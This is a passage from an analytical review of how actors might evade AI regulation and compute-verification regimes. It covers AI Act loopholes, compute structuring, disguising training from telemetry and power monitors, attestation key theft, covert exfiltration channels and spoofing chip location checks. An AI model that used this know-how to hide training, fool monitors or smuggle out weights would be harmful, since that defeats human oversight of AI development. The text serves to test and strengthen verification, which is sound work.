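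Yew and colleagues included a strategy only if it complied with the letter of the Act, went against its intent, and made economic sense for the firm. They sorted these strategies into three tiers by whether the firm gets outside the Act's scope, uses one of its exemptions, or moves into a category with lighter duties.

The Act's scope depends partly on its definition of an AI system, which requires the system to be machine-based and to operate with some autonomy. A firm could have its model give advice that an employee is free to ignore, and then argue that the system has no autonomy. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the public might be no safer. A court could easily reject the argument, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and so is plainly meant to cover systems with humans in charge. Still, similar tactics have worked elsewhere. When the EU began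 to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that didn't legally count as genetically modified.

The main example of an exemption is the one for scientific research. A firm could classify commercial work as research, escape the Act while the work is under way, and do little to keep the resulting data or models out of products. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

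Categories matter because developers of general-purpose models above the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold have extra duties. A developer could train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold but performs nearly as well. Similarly, Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck under US environmental rules, which were less demanding for light trucks than for passenger cars.

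Yew and colleagues also put decentralised training in this tier, because it makes computation hard to measure and gives a developer an excuse for not knowing the total. This fits their own criteria poorly. The Act counts cumulative training computation, so dividing the work among several sites does not reduce the total. Arranging training so that the firm can claim ignorance is close to ordinary evasion. They suggest a technical standard for counting FLOP across sites, which would remove the excuse.

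All of these strategies are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little documentation of firms avoiding the Act and that courts had yet to interpret it, so some of the strategies might prove implausible. They support the hypotheses mainly with precedents from other industries. They also don't estimate what each strategy would save or cost, even though their economic criterion depends on it. €400,000 would not pay for much corporate restructuring, but it might easily justify changing a product's description. They accept that loopholes may be inherent in written law and that some lead to useful innovation, so a legislator might reasonably leave some open.

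### Splitting a run among cloud providers

An evader could avoid reporting without owning any chips by renting them from several cloud companies and keeping each job below the threshold at which the company must report it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing a large bank transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting requirement.

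The simplest way is for the evader to train a model for a while with one provider, then move the half-trained model to another and continue. The evader can also run parts of the job with different providers at the same time and exchange updates between them, much as Rahman's evader does, or disguise the job as something like a weather simulation.

Seferis and Fist think providers could detect all of this by pooling records that they mostly keep already. Each provider would compare a job's total computation, speed and internal bandwidth with thresholds. It would label the job as training if it exceeded all three, and as potential training if it exceeded only one or two. A second procedure would add up the computation in a customer's suspicious jobs over time, including jobs that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeded the legal limit, an inspector would investigate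 further. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest examining individual jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

The argument is strongest for jobs that run in sequence, since a run cut into ten pieces still needs the same total computation. An evader who adds fake activity to disguise a job must still do all the computation that training requires.

Parallel jobs are harder. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a visible exchange of data at regular intervals. Rahman is much less optimistic about spotting such traffic, partly because the observer in that case is an internet company, which sees only an encrypted stream. A cloud provider also sees how hard the chips at each end are working. At 40 Mbit/s, a site would send about 430 GB a day, and a provider could reasonably ask a customer why a busy cluster was sending so much. Seferis and Fist concede that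 their method would fail if separate parts of a model could train with almost no communication.

But a red team would probably start with the customer's identity. The second procedure adds up jobs for one customer at a time, so it depends on providers noticing that ten front companies belong to the same evader. Seferis and Fist assume that identity checks will establish who runs which jobs. They also assume that there are fewer than ten capable providers and that these will report large jobs to one another or to a central body, which would require cooperation between the United States, the EU and China. An evader with its own chips would not appear in the records.

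An evader could also divide a 10²⁶ FLOP run into more than a hundred equal parts, each below 10²⁴ FLOP. A provider would then notice the parts only by their speed or internal bandwidth, and thresholds low enough to catch them might also flag many innocent customers. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed violations and expect few customers to be affected. But they did not run the procedures on real or simulated records, so nobody knows how many false alarms there would be. The phrase "likely feasible" in their title is reasonable, but the argument still needs to be tested.

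### When the enforcer is the adversary

A rule can also fail because officials use it for something its drafters never intended. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (Chilson, 2024), which Yew and colleagues cite, looks for such uses of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Chilson played the part of an enforcer as the bill neared its final votes. He is a lawyer and computer scientist who once worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, and he had opposed the bill from the start.

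In one scenario, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of computers from starting and causes $400 million of damage. The company had checked its code with a tool built on a large AI model, and an ambitious prosecutor goes after the model's developer because it is rich and well known. The damage is below the bill's threshold of $500 million, but the bill also covers other grave harms "of comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million is comparable. The accident itself then becomes the main evidence that the developer didn't take reasonable care.

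In the other scenario, officials want to stop AI development altogether. The bill requires developers to send the state a copy of their safety plan. The officials open an investigation into each plan as it arrives and ask a court to halt training until the investigation ends.

Chilson's exercise has the same limits as the work on the EU Act. He did not test his scenarios on judges or prosecutors, and a critic of a bill has a motive to imagine the worst possible official. He mentions an auditor who follows the letter of the law to keep a client happy, but he does not develop the idea, so the exercise shows little about how firms would cheat.

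Wording that makes a rule harder to evade can also give enforcers more discretion. A phrase such as "comparable severity" is hard to get around because it has no exact boundary, but that vagueness also lets a prosecutor stretch it. A limit of 1,280 GB leaves officials almost no discretion, but an evader can work out exactly how many chips to buy to stay within it. A red team that plays only the evader will keep recommending broader wording without seeing what an enforcer might do with it.

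### Automated searches

Looking for loopholes by hand takes a lot of expert time, so several researchers have tried to automate it using tax law, which has many known schemes to test against. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated selected corporate tax rules into computer code. Their program starts with an American company that owns a patent. The company can create subsidiaries and license the patent to them or transfer it, and the program calculates the after-tax profit of each arrangement.

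The program then compares arrangements that do the same business in the same countries. If the law treated them equally, they would yield roughly the same profit. Instead, the profits clustered at distinct levels, and the most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law. These provisions belong to the "Dutch sandwich", part of a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

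This is a good result for a prototype, but Fratrič and colleagues chose the laws and the available moves with that scheme in mind. A search can only find loopholes in rules that someone has entered. The team also tried using language models to turn plain English into code, but at some settings the models never gave a correct answer.

The chip definition is much easier to test this way because it is mostly numbers. Rahman ran a small search of this sort in his study, filling a site up to the speed limit with each of nine types of hardware in turn. The site's memory ranged from 544 GB to 4,000 GB, with the A100 at the top, a weakness the drafters could have found with a spreadsheet.

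Most laws contain too many words like "reasonable" and "intended" for this to work, so other researchers have given the text directly to language models. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes Shelter Check, a dataset built from 36 known American tax strategies, 29 of them from a public list kept by the tax authority. Each strategy took a tax expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. For each one, the dataset gives the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and goals, the steps, and a replacement for one step that makes the strategy fail.

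The researchers asked four models whether each strategy was viable, meaning that a taxpayer could reasonably defend it even if it might lose in court. They asked about the working version of each strategy and then the broken one, both times without an expert's explanation.

| Model | Working strategies called viable | Broken strategies called viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
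| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

The models accepted almost every working strategy, but also between a third and 86 per cent of the broken ones. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether a broken strategy was legally correct, the first three models made no mistakes. That score means very little, because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until those models rejected all of them. The rewriting probably also made the broken strategies easier to spot under the looser question.

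False alarms would be a serious problem in a real search, where most ideas don't work. Suppose a program proposes 100 schemes and only five are viable. At o3's error rates, the program would approve about five viable schemes and 32 that don't work, and an expensive lawyer would have to examine all 37. Newer models may well do better than these four, which date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also asked models to invent complete strategies. No model did so reliably, but o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, produced one that worked and that the researchers believe is new. For a drafter who can still change the text, finding one real loophole may justify checking many false alarms. A tax adviser could run the same search after the law has passed, and would have no reason to publish any loopholes they found.

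## Can AI training be disguised from a monitor?

Even under a carefully worded treaty, the owner of a data centre can declare that its chips only run inference and then train a model on them. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a monitor could detect this. Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, and Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Both monitors detected most disguised training, and both were least effective against the same disguise.

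Training leaves traces because it involves more computation than inference. During inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update, which applies the corrections. Training on a given text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it. An evader can spread the extra energy use over a longer period or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it.

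### Nine signals and five rounds

Nvidia's chips report how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these nine signals once a second. The signals contain no code, data or parameters, so an owner can share them without revealing trade secrets, and recording them doesn't slow the chip down. A more detailed method that Rahman and Tajdari cite adds 12 to 53 times the original running time.

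The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200. In 867 runs the chips trained a model, and the researchers had disguised the training in 421 of those. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

A snapshot of a chip's activity isn't enough to identify training. In a side test on an H100, 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training had the same ratio of computation to memory traffic as training. The monitor therefore takes 30 seconds of readings at a time and calculates 166 statistics from them, such as how regularly the power rises and falls. A random forest, a program that combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees, then labels each 30-second period as training or not.

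The monitor correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of windows across nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones, but the researchers had built it using other runs of the same disguises. When they built it without data from one chip model, it still correctly labelled more than 99 per cent of undisguised work on that chip, so a verifier might not have to rebuild the monitor for each new Nvidia chip.

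In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to exploit the current monitor's weaknesses, measured how often it missed them, and then retrained it on examples. They finished with 20 families of disguise.

| Round | Class of disguise | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining, with that disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
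| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations of disguises on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises spread over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Attacks based on knowledge of the monitor | 6–100% | 43–87% |

After retraining on a disguise, the monitor detected it every time, but a real evader would probably use a new one. The last column therefore shows results from leave-one-strategy-out testing. For each of the 20 families of disguises, Rahman and Tajdari retrained the monitor on all the data except that family, then tested it on that family. All the disguises still came from the same two people, so a stranger's might be less like the training data than the held-out families were.

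On average, the monitor detected 95.2 per cent of training under an unfamiliar disguise, or 92.2 per cent with the round-five attacks included. These averages weight every family of disguises equally, but an evader would choose the most effective one. For an evader who knew nothing about the monitor, that was running the chip well below its capacity, and the monitor detected training disguised this way only 59 per cent of the time. This disguise was one of the simplest and one of the first the researchers tried. Rahman and Tajdari published their catalogue, so anyone building a future monitor can include this disguise in the data. The 59 per cent is therefore better read as a warning about other simple disguises that may be missing from the catalogue.

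The monitor did best on training that used several chips at once, detecting at least 99.6 per cent of it under every disguise, because the chips have to exchange data, which leaves its own pattern in the readings. This matters more than the single-chip results, since no one can train a very large model on one chip. But the largest machine in the study had eight chips, and a large training run uses thousands, joined by different kinds of link. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to stay recognisable at that scale. They built all their disguises with standard software, and an evader that wrote its own low-level code might hide training better.

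### An evader that has studied the monitor

The fifth round was a white-box test of the monitor from round four. One tactic exploited the way the monitor divided time into windows. Another used a copy of the monitor so the evader knew when to pause training. The best of these attacks escaped detection 94 per cent of the time.

Retraining the monitor on some of the white-box attacks helped it detect the others. It detected an unfamiliar attack 87 per cent of the time on average when the evader trained all of a model's parameters, but only 43 per cent when the evader used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA already leaves a faint trace, and the evader made it fainter by mixing in a lot of ordinary inference.

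Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box case "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the monitor. That comparison is reasonable if the evader is a cloud customer, but the white-box case would be normal between rival states that had agreed on the monitor's design.

The evasion rate then depends heavily on who adapts last. If the verifier can retrain the monitor without showing anyone the result, the figures of 43 to 87 per cent apply. If the other side must approve every new version, an evader can study it before it goes into use, and the verifier should expect something closer to the 94 per cent evasion rate. To retrain the monitor on a disguise, the verifier also needs examples of it, which it can get only by catching the evader or by inventing the same disguise itself.

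LoRA, the hardest disguise to detect, normally starts from a finished model, so it suits someone who wants to modify a model in secret. A state that wants to exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by building a new model would have to train all the parameters on many chips, where the monitor did much better.

### How many alarms would be real?

Across the collection, the monitor recognised 98.9 per cent of training windows and raised a false alarm in 3.06 per cent of the others. About 97 per cent of its alarms were correct, but 867 of the 1,404 runs were training. That percentage would probably be lower at a site its owner has declared for inference, where there should be hardly any training.

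Suppose a verifier examines 10,000 windows and 100 of them contain training. The monitor flags about 99 of the 100, along with 3.06 per cent of the other 9,900, which is about 303 false alarms. About one in four of the 402 alarms is real. If there were 10 training windows instead of 100, about one alarm in 32 would be real.

A chip produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds each day, so an innocent chip would set off about 88 false alarms a day. In a large data centre, 10,000 such chips would set off about 880,000 a day, too many for any inspectorate to investigate.

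Watching the same chip for longer should help. If errors in different windows were independent, a verifier could investigate only jobs that triggered two alarms in a row. Out of 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training, it would investigate about 98 training jobs and 9 others. Over 100 windows, a chip running undisguised training would set off about 99 alarms, and a chip doing other work about three. Even a chip running disguised training that escaped detection in 57 per cent of windows would set off 43.

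But the errors are almost certainly not independent. An inference job that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it five minutes later. The study's results for different window lengths hint at this. Accuracy was 98.15 per cent with five seconds of readings and stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 per cent with windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. If the errors were independent, two minutes of readings should have brought accuracy much closer to 100 per cent, so some jobs apparently keep resembling a different type of job however long the monitor watches within that range.

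The same doubt applies to missed violations. A detection rate of 43 per cent could mean that the monitor flags 43 per cent of the windows in every LoRA run, in which case longer observation would eventually catch them all. It could also mean that the monitor always catches some versions of the disguise and never catches others, in which case longer observation would not help. A verifier would need to know which is true before relying on repeated observation.

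The random forest estimates the probability that a window contains training, and the verifier can also choose how high this must be to trigger an alarm. A cloud company that doesn't want to annoy its customers would set it high. An inspector looking for secret training would set it low and accept more false alarms, which is acceptable if an alarm only leads to a further check, such as a request for the job's records. The 3.06 per cent figure may be too low for a real data centre, because the recordings included no chatbots serving many users at once and no large data-processing jobs.

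### A probe on the power cable

Telemetry comes from the owner's equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp wanted a signal that the verifier could collect itself, so they measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200. Their probe took about 10 million readings a second, compared with one a second in the telemetry study, but it measured only current.

They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 openly available language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 250 covered other work. Their detector, also a random forest, sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models not in its training data. The most recognisable part of training was the update at the end of each step. An update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the processor briefly draws less power.

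The researchers then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four disguises on all 17 models. The table shows how often the detector detected each disguise when trained only on ordinary recordings, and when also trained on the other three disguises. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals across the models. The last column shows how much each disguise slowed training on four of the models, compared with ordinary training of all the parameters.

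| Disguise | Detected, ordinary data only | Detected, other disguises added | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect. Its updates took up only about 1 per cent of a recording, too little to affect statistics calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for the brief drop in power that each update causes. With this rule, the detector caught at least 98 per cent of diluted LoRA.

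That result is less impressive than it looks, because they designed the rule after seeing the disguise it was meant to catch. They chose its threshold to give no false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but when they set the threshold on part of the recordings and tested it on the rest, there were some. An evader that knew about the rule would presumably try to hide the drop in power. The study did not test this in a further round, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's evader had studied the monitor it was trying to fool. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement over 43 per cent comes from the better instrument and how much from an easier opponent. Gargiulo and Kulp also give the telemetry study's average for unseen disguises as 98.2 per cent, but the average was 92.2 per cent, and 98.2 per cent was the overall accuracy.

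The probe may not need to be so fast. Almost all of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95 per cent when the researchers kept only one reading in every 256. A verifier could probably use much simpler equipment and record for longer. Longer recordings would be important because the researchers arranged the training so that every five-second recording contained at least one full update, and updates in a large training run might be less frequent.

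The tests also covered only one chip, with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. In the recorded inference, the models read text but did not write any. A working chatbot does both, so nobody knows how many false alarms one would cause.

The loss of speed is a useful result because Rahman and Tajdari had left it to future research. A disguise that cuts speed by 28 per cent extends a 100-day training run to 139 days, and a cut of 69 per cent extends it to about 326 days. With the 10 per cent monthly risk of exposure assumed earlier, the chance of discovery rises from 29 per cent for the undisguised run to 68 per cent for the slowest. The evader could keep to 100 days by using more than three times as many chips, but then it would have to obtain and explain them. These drawbacks would probably ruin a company that was racing its competitors, but a government with a lot of chips and no particular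 deadline might accept them.

### Forged readings

All of these detection rates assume that the verifier receives true readings, but today's chips do not guarantee this for telemetry. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that whoever controls the computer around a chip can reset, forge or suppress its counters, and that even an H100 has no sealed log. An owner could therefore train a model at full speed, without disguising the work, while sending the verifier readings from an innocent job.

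A cloud customer can't do this, because the cloud company controls the computer and collects the readings. The telemetry results are therefore most useful for Seferis and Fist's plan, which depends on each cloud company being able to recognise training on its own chips.

Rahman and Tajdari list three hardware requirements for an owner that monitors itself. The owner must be unable to alter readings between the sensor and the monitor. The chip must sign the readings in a way that prevents anyone from resending old ones. The verifier must be able to confirm that the monitoring software is the approved version and not a copy that labels everything as inference. Rahman and Tajdari did not test any of these protections, and they acknowledge that their results shift the problem from recognising training to securing hardware.

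Even a simple power meter would make forgery harder. In a test of 49 jobs, a desktop computer was plugged into a meter, and the meter's readings were compared with the chip's own. For ordinary work the two rose and fell together, although with a typical error of 38 watts, so a meter would expose a crude forgery more easily than a careful one. The meter also measured power use that the chip didn't report. Several disguises made the computer's main processor work hard, and the computer drew 180 to 230 watts more than the chip's readings could account for, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

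Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid the need for trustworthy readings. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else. On an Nvidia T4 and an H100, they tested puzzles that load different parts of the chip. The delays generally grew with the size of the language model running at the same time.

Another of their tests fills most of the chip's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, the verifier asks for a calculation that uses all of the data. An owner who has moved some of it elsewhere to make room for a model will answer late, because the chip has to fetch that data over a slower link. With 60 GB of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure. A model with 72 billion parameters was detected this way because it pushed part of the data out of memory.

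These tests show that a chip is busy, but not what it is doing. All the language models in the experiments were running inference. Monfared and colleagues don't give rates of false alarms or missed cases, and they describe the results as indicators, not proof. The memory test takes up about three-quarters of an H100's 80 GB, so it would suit chips that are supposed to be idle better than those supposed to be serving customers.

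The tests can distinguish one type of chip from another but can't tell two H100s apart, which is a further problem for a treaty. Monfared and colleagues accept that an owner could use an identical chip to answer the puzzles. An evader could therefore solve them on a spare H100 while the monitored one trained an AI model, unless the verifier also knew where every chip was.

### Attestation and the 2025 attacks

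The more common proposal relies on confidential computing, in which a processor runs work inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the data there, so that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change it. It also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign statements, called attestations, about what it is running. A verifier that trusts the manufacturer can check the signature remotely. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell such hardware, and it seems like a natural way to protect telemetry.

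In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection. They placed a device between the processor and the memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and used the recordings to work out secret keys belonging to Intel and AMD processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000, and some of the keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

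The attack also affected AI chips. The researchers did not break into the AI chip itself, but Nvidia's system relies partly on the processor beside it. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use the stolen keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI work without any of the protections. Under a treaty, an attestation could therefore have a valid signature and still be false.

Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, used similar devices on servers with an older type of memory. Intel (2025) responded to the new attack by saying that it still considered physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Nvidia also excludes advanced physical attacks from its protection, according to Monfared and colleagues.

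The manufacturers' position makes sense for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents a server worries about hackers, other customers and perhaps a dishonest employee, and it relies on the cloud company to keep outsiders from physically tampering with the server. Under a treaty, the party being monitored owns the building, so it can open any machine, work on it for months, and practise on identical machines bought for the purpose.

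A manufacturer can stop trusting a key once it knows the key has been stolen. The researchers reported their attack, but a state that had extracted a key would not disclose it, and the verifier would go on receiving valid signatures. This is a problem for the protections that Rahman and Tajdari ask for, because signed telemetry is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it.

The power probe avoids this weakness, since the verifier owns it and the chip doesn't have to report anything. But it has to sit inside the suspect's data centre, and Gargiulo and Kulp say it would need its own protection against tampering and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Someone must make sure the cable it is clamped to still feeds the right chip.

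### Sealing the machines

An attacker has to open the machine to install a device like the one in *TEE.fail*, so an obvious fix is an enclosure that shows when someone has opened it. Inspectors could examine the enclosure as the IAEA examines seals on nuclear material. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) mentions tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among current proposals.

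An enclosure only protects a key that is still secret when the inspectors close it. For chips that a state has owned for years, inspectors may have no way to tell whether it is. Repairs would also be a problem. Cankaya and colleagues use a figure from Meta's training of Llama 3 of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day. If even one of these required opening an enclosure, an inspector would have to be present every day, and each repair would give the owner an opportunity to tamper.

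### Recomputing the work

A verifier can also check the work done on the chips. The owner keeps a record of every job, including its inputs and outputs, and gives the verifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from the record, and if the owner later changes the record, its hash changes too. The verifier picks some records at random, repeats the calculations on a computer it trusts, and compares the results. If a chip was training when the owner recorded it as answering questions, the outputs won't match.

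Only a small sample is necessary. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of records were false, 300 checks would find at least one false record 95 per cent of the time, however large the data centre is. An evader that falsified only 0.1 per cent would make very slow progress, and about 3,000 checks would still catch it 95 per cent of the time.

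The trusted computer becomes the obvious target, as in the six-layer scheme. MIRI's reference design repeats each calculation on several different kinds of trusted machine, so an evader would have to corrupt all of them. Recomputation only tests work that the owner recorded, and an evader would leave the secret training out of the records, so the design also includes compute accounting and wipes the chips' memory.

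Repeated calculations don't always match exactly, because chips round off numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. A verifier that demanded a perfect match would accuse honest owners, but allowing small differences leaves an evader some room to hide things in them.

### Recording the traffic

Training a model in secret is of little use if the owner can't get it out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a device on every data link between a data centre and the outside world to hash everything that passes. The verifier receives only the hashes, but can later pick any of them and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the work that supposedly produced it. Data that doesn't correspond to any declared work would stand out.

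The device also has to stop messages hidden in internet traffic. The owner could encode them in the timing of data packets or in technical fields that can take almost any value, so the device sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers. Neither side could trust random numbers chosen by the other, so each commits to a number without revealing it, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them.

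Neither side has to trust the other's processors in this design, because optical splitters give each side a copy of the light passing through the cables. The owner can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the device overwrote the right fields. Cankaya and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on a shared chip because a capable state could sabotage one during design or manufacture, and nobody could repair it afterwards. The attack in *TEE.fail* would help an evader very little here, because the design doesn't depend on a secret key inside the owner's machines.

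However, the device can't detect training that stays inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues leave recording traffic between chips to later work. Incoming data is also hard to control, since customers can type whatever they like into a chatbot.

They also estimate how much data could still leak out. The largest leak comes from the small differences that recomputation has to tolerate, which would let an owner hide about 0.1 bits in each token that a language model produces. A data centre with 200,000 chips might produce 400 million tokens a second, so it could leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be sent out in less than three days. The secret training over the internet that Rahman simulated needs about the same rate at each site.

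This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy with inference and the owner controls all the answers. The leak would shrink if chips produced exactly the same result every time, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent software that makes them do so while slowing them only slightly. Other leaks are much smaller; an owner that used fake hardware failures as a code, for example, could send only about 1,000 bits a day.

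The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have tested the idea only in a software simulation. It ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They want specialists in computer and physical security to red-team both the device and the wider monitoring scheme. Those specialists might bypass the device entirely, since radio signals and power lines can also carry data out of a building.

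## Can chips be hidden or moved out of sight?

A verifier can only monitor a chip if it knows where the chip is. An evader could move chips out of a monitored data centre, or buy chips without the verifier's knowledge and hide them, instead of disguising its training. Researchers have mostly studied these methods in theory, although cases of alleged chip smuggling give some idea of what evaders do in practice.

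### Timing the reply

A verifier can check a chip's location by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a server sends the chip a question and gets an answer 10 milliseconds later. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so the round trip is at most 3,000 km and the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. If the signal travels through optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, since an evader might send the signal by radio. Each server's limit draws a circle on the map, and with servers in several places, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

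An evader can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answers, but can't make it seem nearer. Suppose a company in Singapore buys chips and moves them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach the chips and return, so a 10-millisecond limit would expose the move. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges this kind of timing check the most promising way to verify location. It needs only software, and IAPS thinks it would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

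However, a fast answer only proves that something near the server answered. The chip identifies itself by signing its answer with a secret key, as it does for attestation. An evader who extracts the key can leave a decoy in Singapore to answer questions while the real chip works in Shenzhen. A red team would therefore attack the key rather than the timing.

### Identifying a chip without a key

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that specialised laboratory equipment might extract the keys from Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use). They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences that arise during manufacture.

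The fingerprinting program makes the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and the record of that order is the fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the details of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a chip goes on sale, the manufacturer runs the program with many secret seeds and stores the results. The verifier later sends the chip one of these seeds that it hasn't used before, so an evader can't reuse recorded replies. The verifier then times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the stored one.

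Tee and Happel tested the idea with 480 runs on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, using two seeds per chip and ten runs per seed. They stored the fingerprints from eight of every ten runs and matched each of the other two to the closest stored fingerprint. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent.

These results are encouraging but come from a very small test. The 95 per cent interval for the second figure goes down to 98.5 per cent. An error rate of 1.5 per cent would mean 15,000 wrong identifications among a million chips, and the true rate could be higher because each chip would have far more near-matches than it had among 24. The test also always matched each chip to the closest stored fingerprint. A verifier facing a decoy would need to be able to reject every match, which requires a rule for how close a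 match must be.

Tee and Happel did not test whether fingerprints change with temperature, age or transport, and nobody tried to fake one. They say that establishing security would probably take several rounds of red-teaming. A red team could start with the run time of about 2.9 seconds. An evader who ran the program 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide another 4,350 km at the speed of light, which is well over the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. If the verifier instead timed a quick reply and took the fingerprint separately, a decoy could send the reply and forward the fingerprint request to the real chip.

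Each check also uses up a seed, so checking a chip every week for five years would take 260 seeds. Recording each seed eight times, as in the test, would take the manufacturer about 100 minutes per chip before sale. Chips already on the market have no stored fingerprints, and an owner with something to hide would not volunteer them for registration.

As a further defence, Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an evader who defeats the known ones could still be caught by another. But a program held in reserve only helps if somebody ran it on every chip before sale, so it would have to stay secret even while the factory was using it. Keeping programs secret would also be hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Baker and colleagues that rival states should agree on and publish the design of monitoring equipment.

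### The Chip Security Act

The United States may require location checks before anyone has answered these questions. The Chip Security Act is a bill to stop buyers from diverting advanced American chips to countries such as China. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026 it received the last approval it needed to be included in the final version of the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

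*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The final wording may differ, although Eastland's sources say that negotiators made few changes to the bill. The mechanism could be a location check based on response time, a periodic on-site audit, or a written assurance from a trusted American company. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review, checks based on a signal from the chip are the hardest of these to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, found that they are also the cheapest. Smugglers would presumably look for exporters that had chosen one of the other options.

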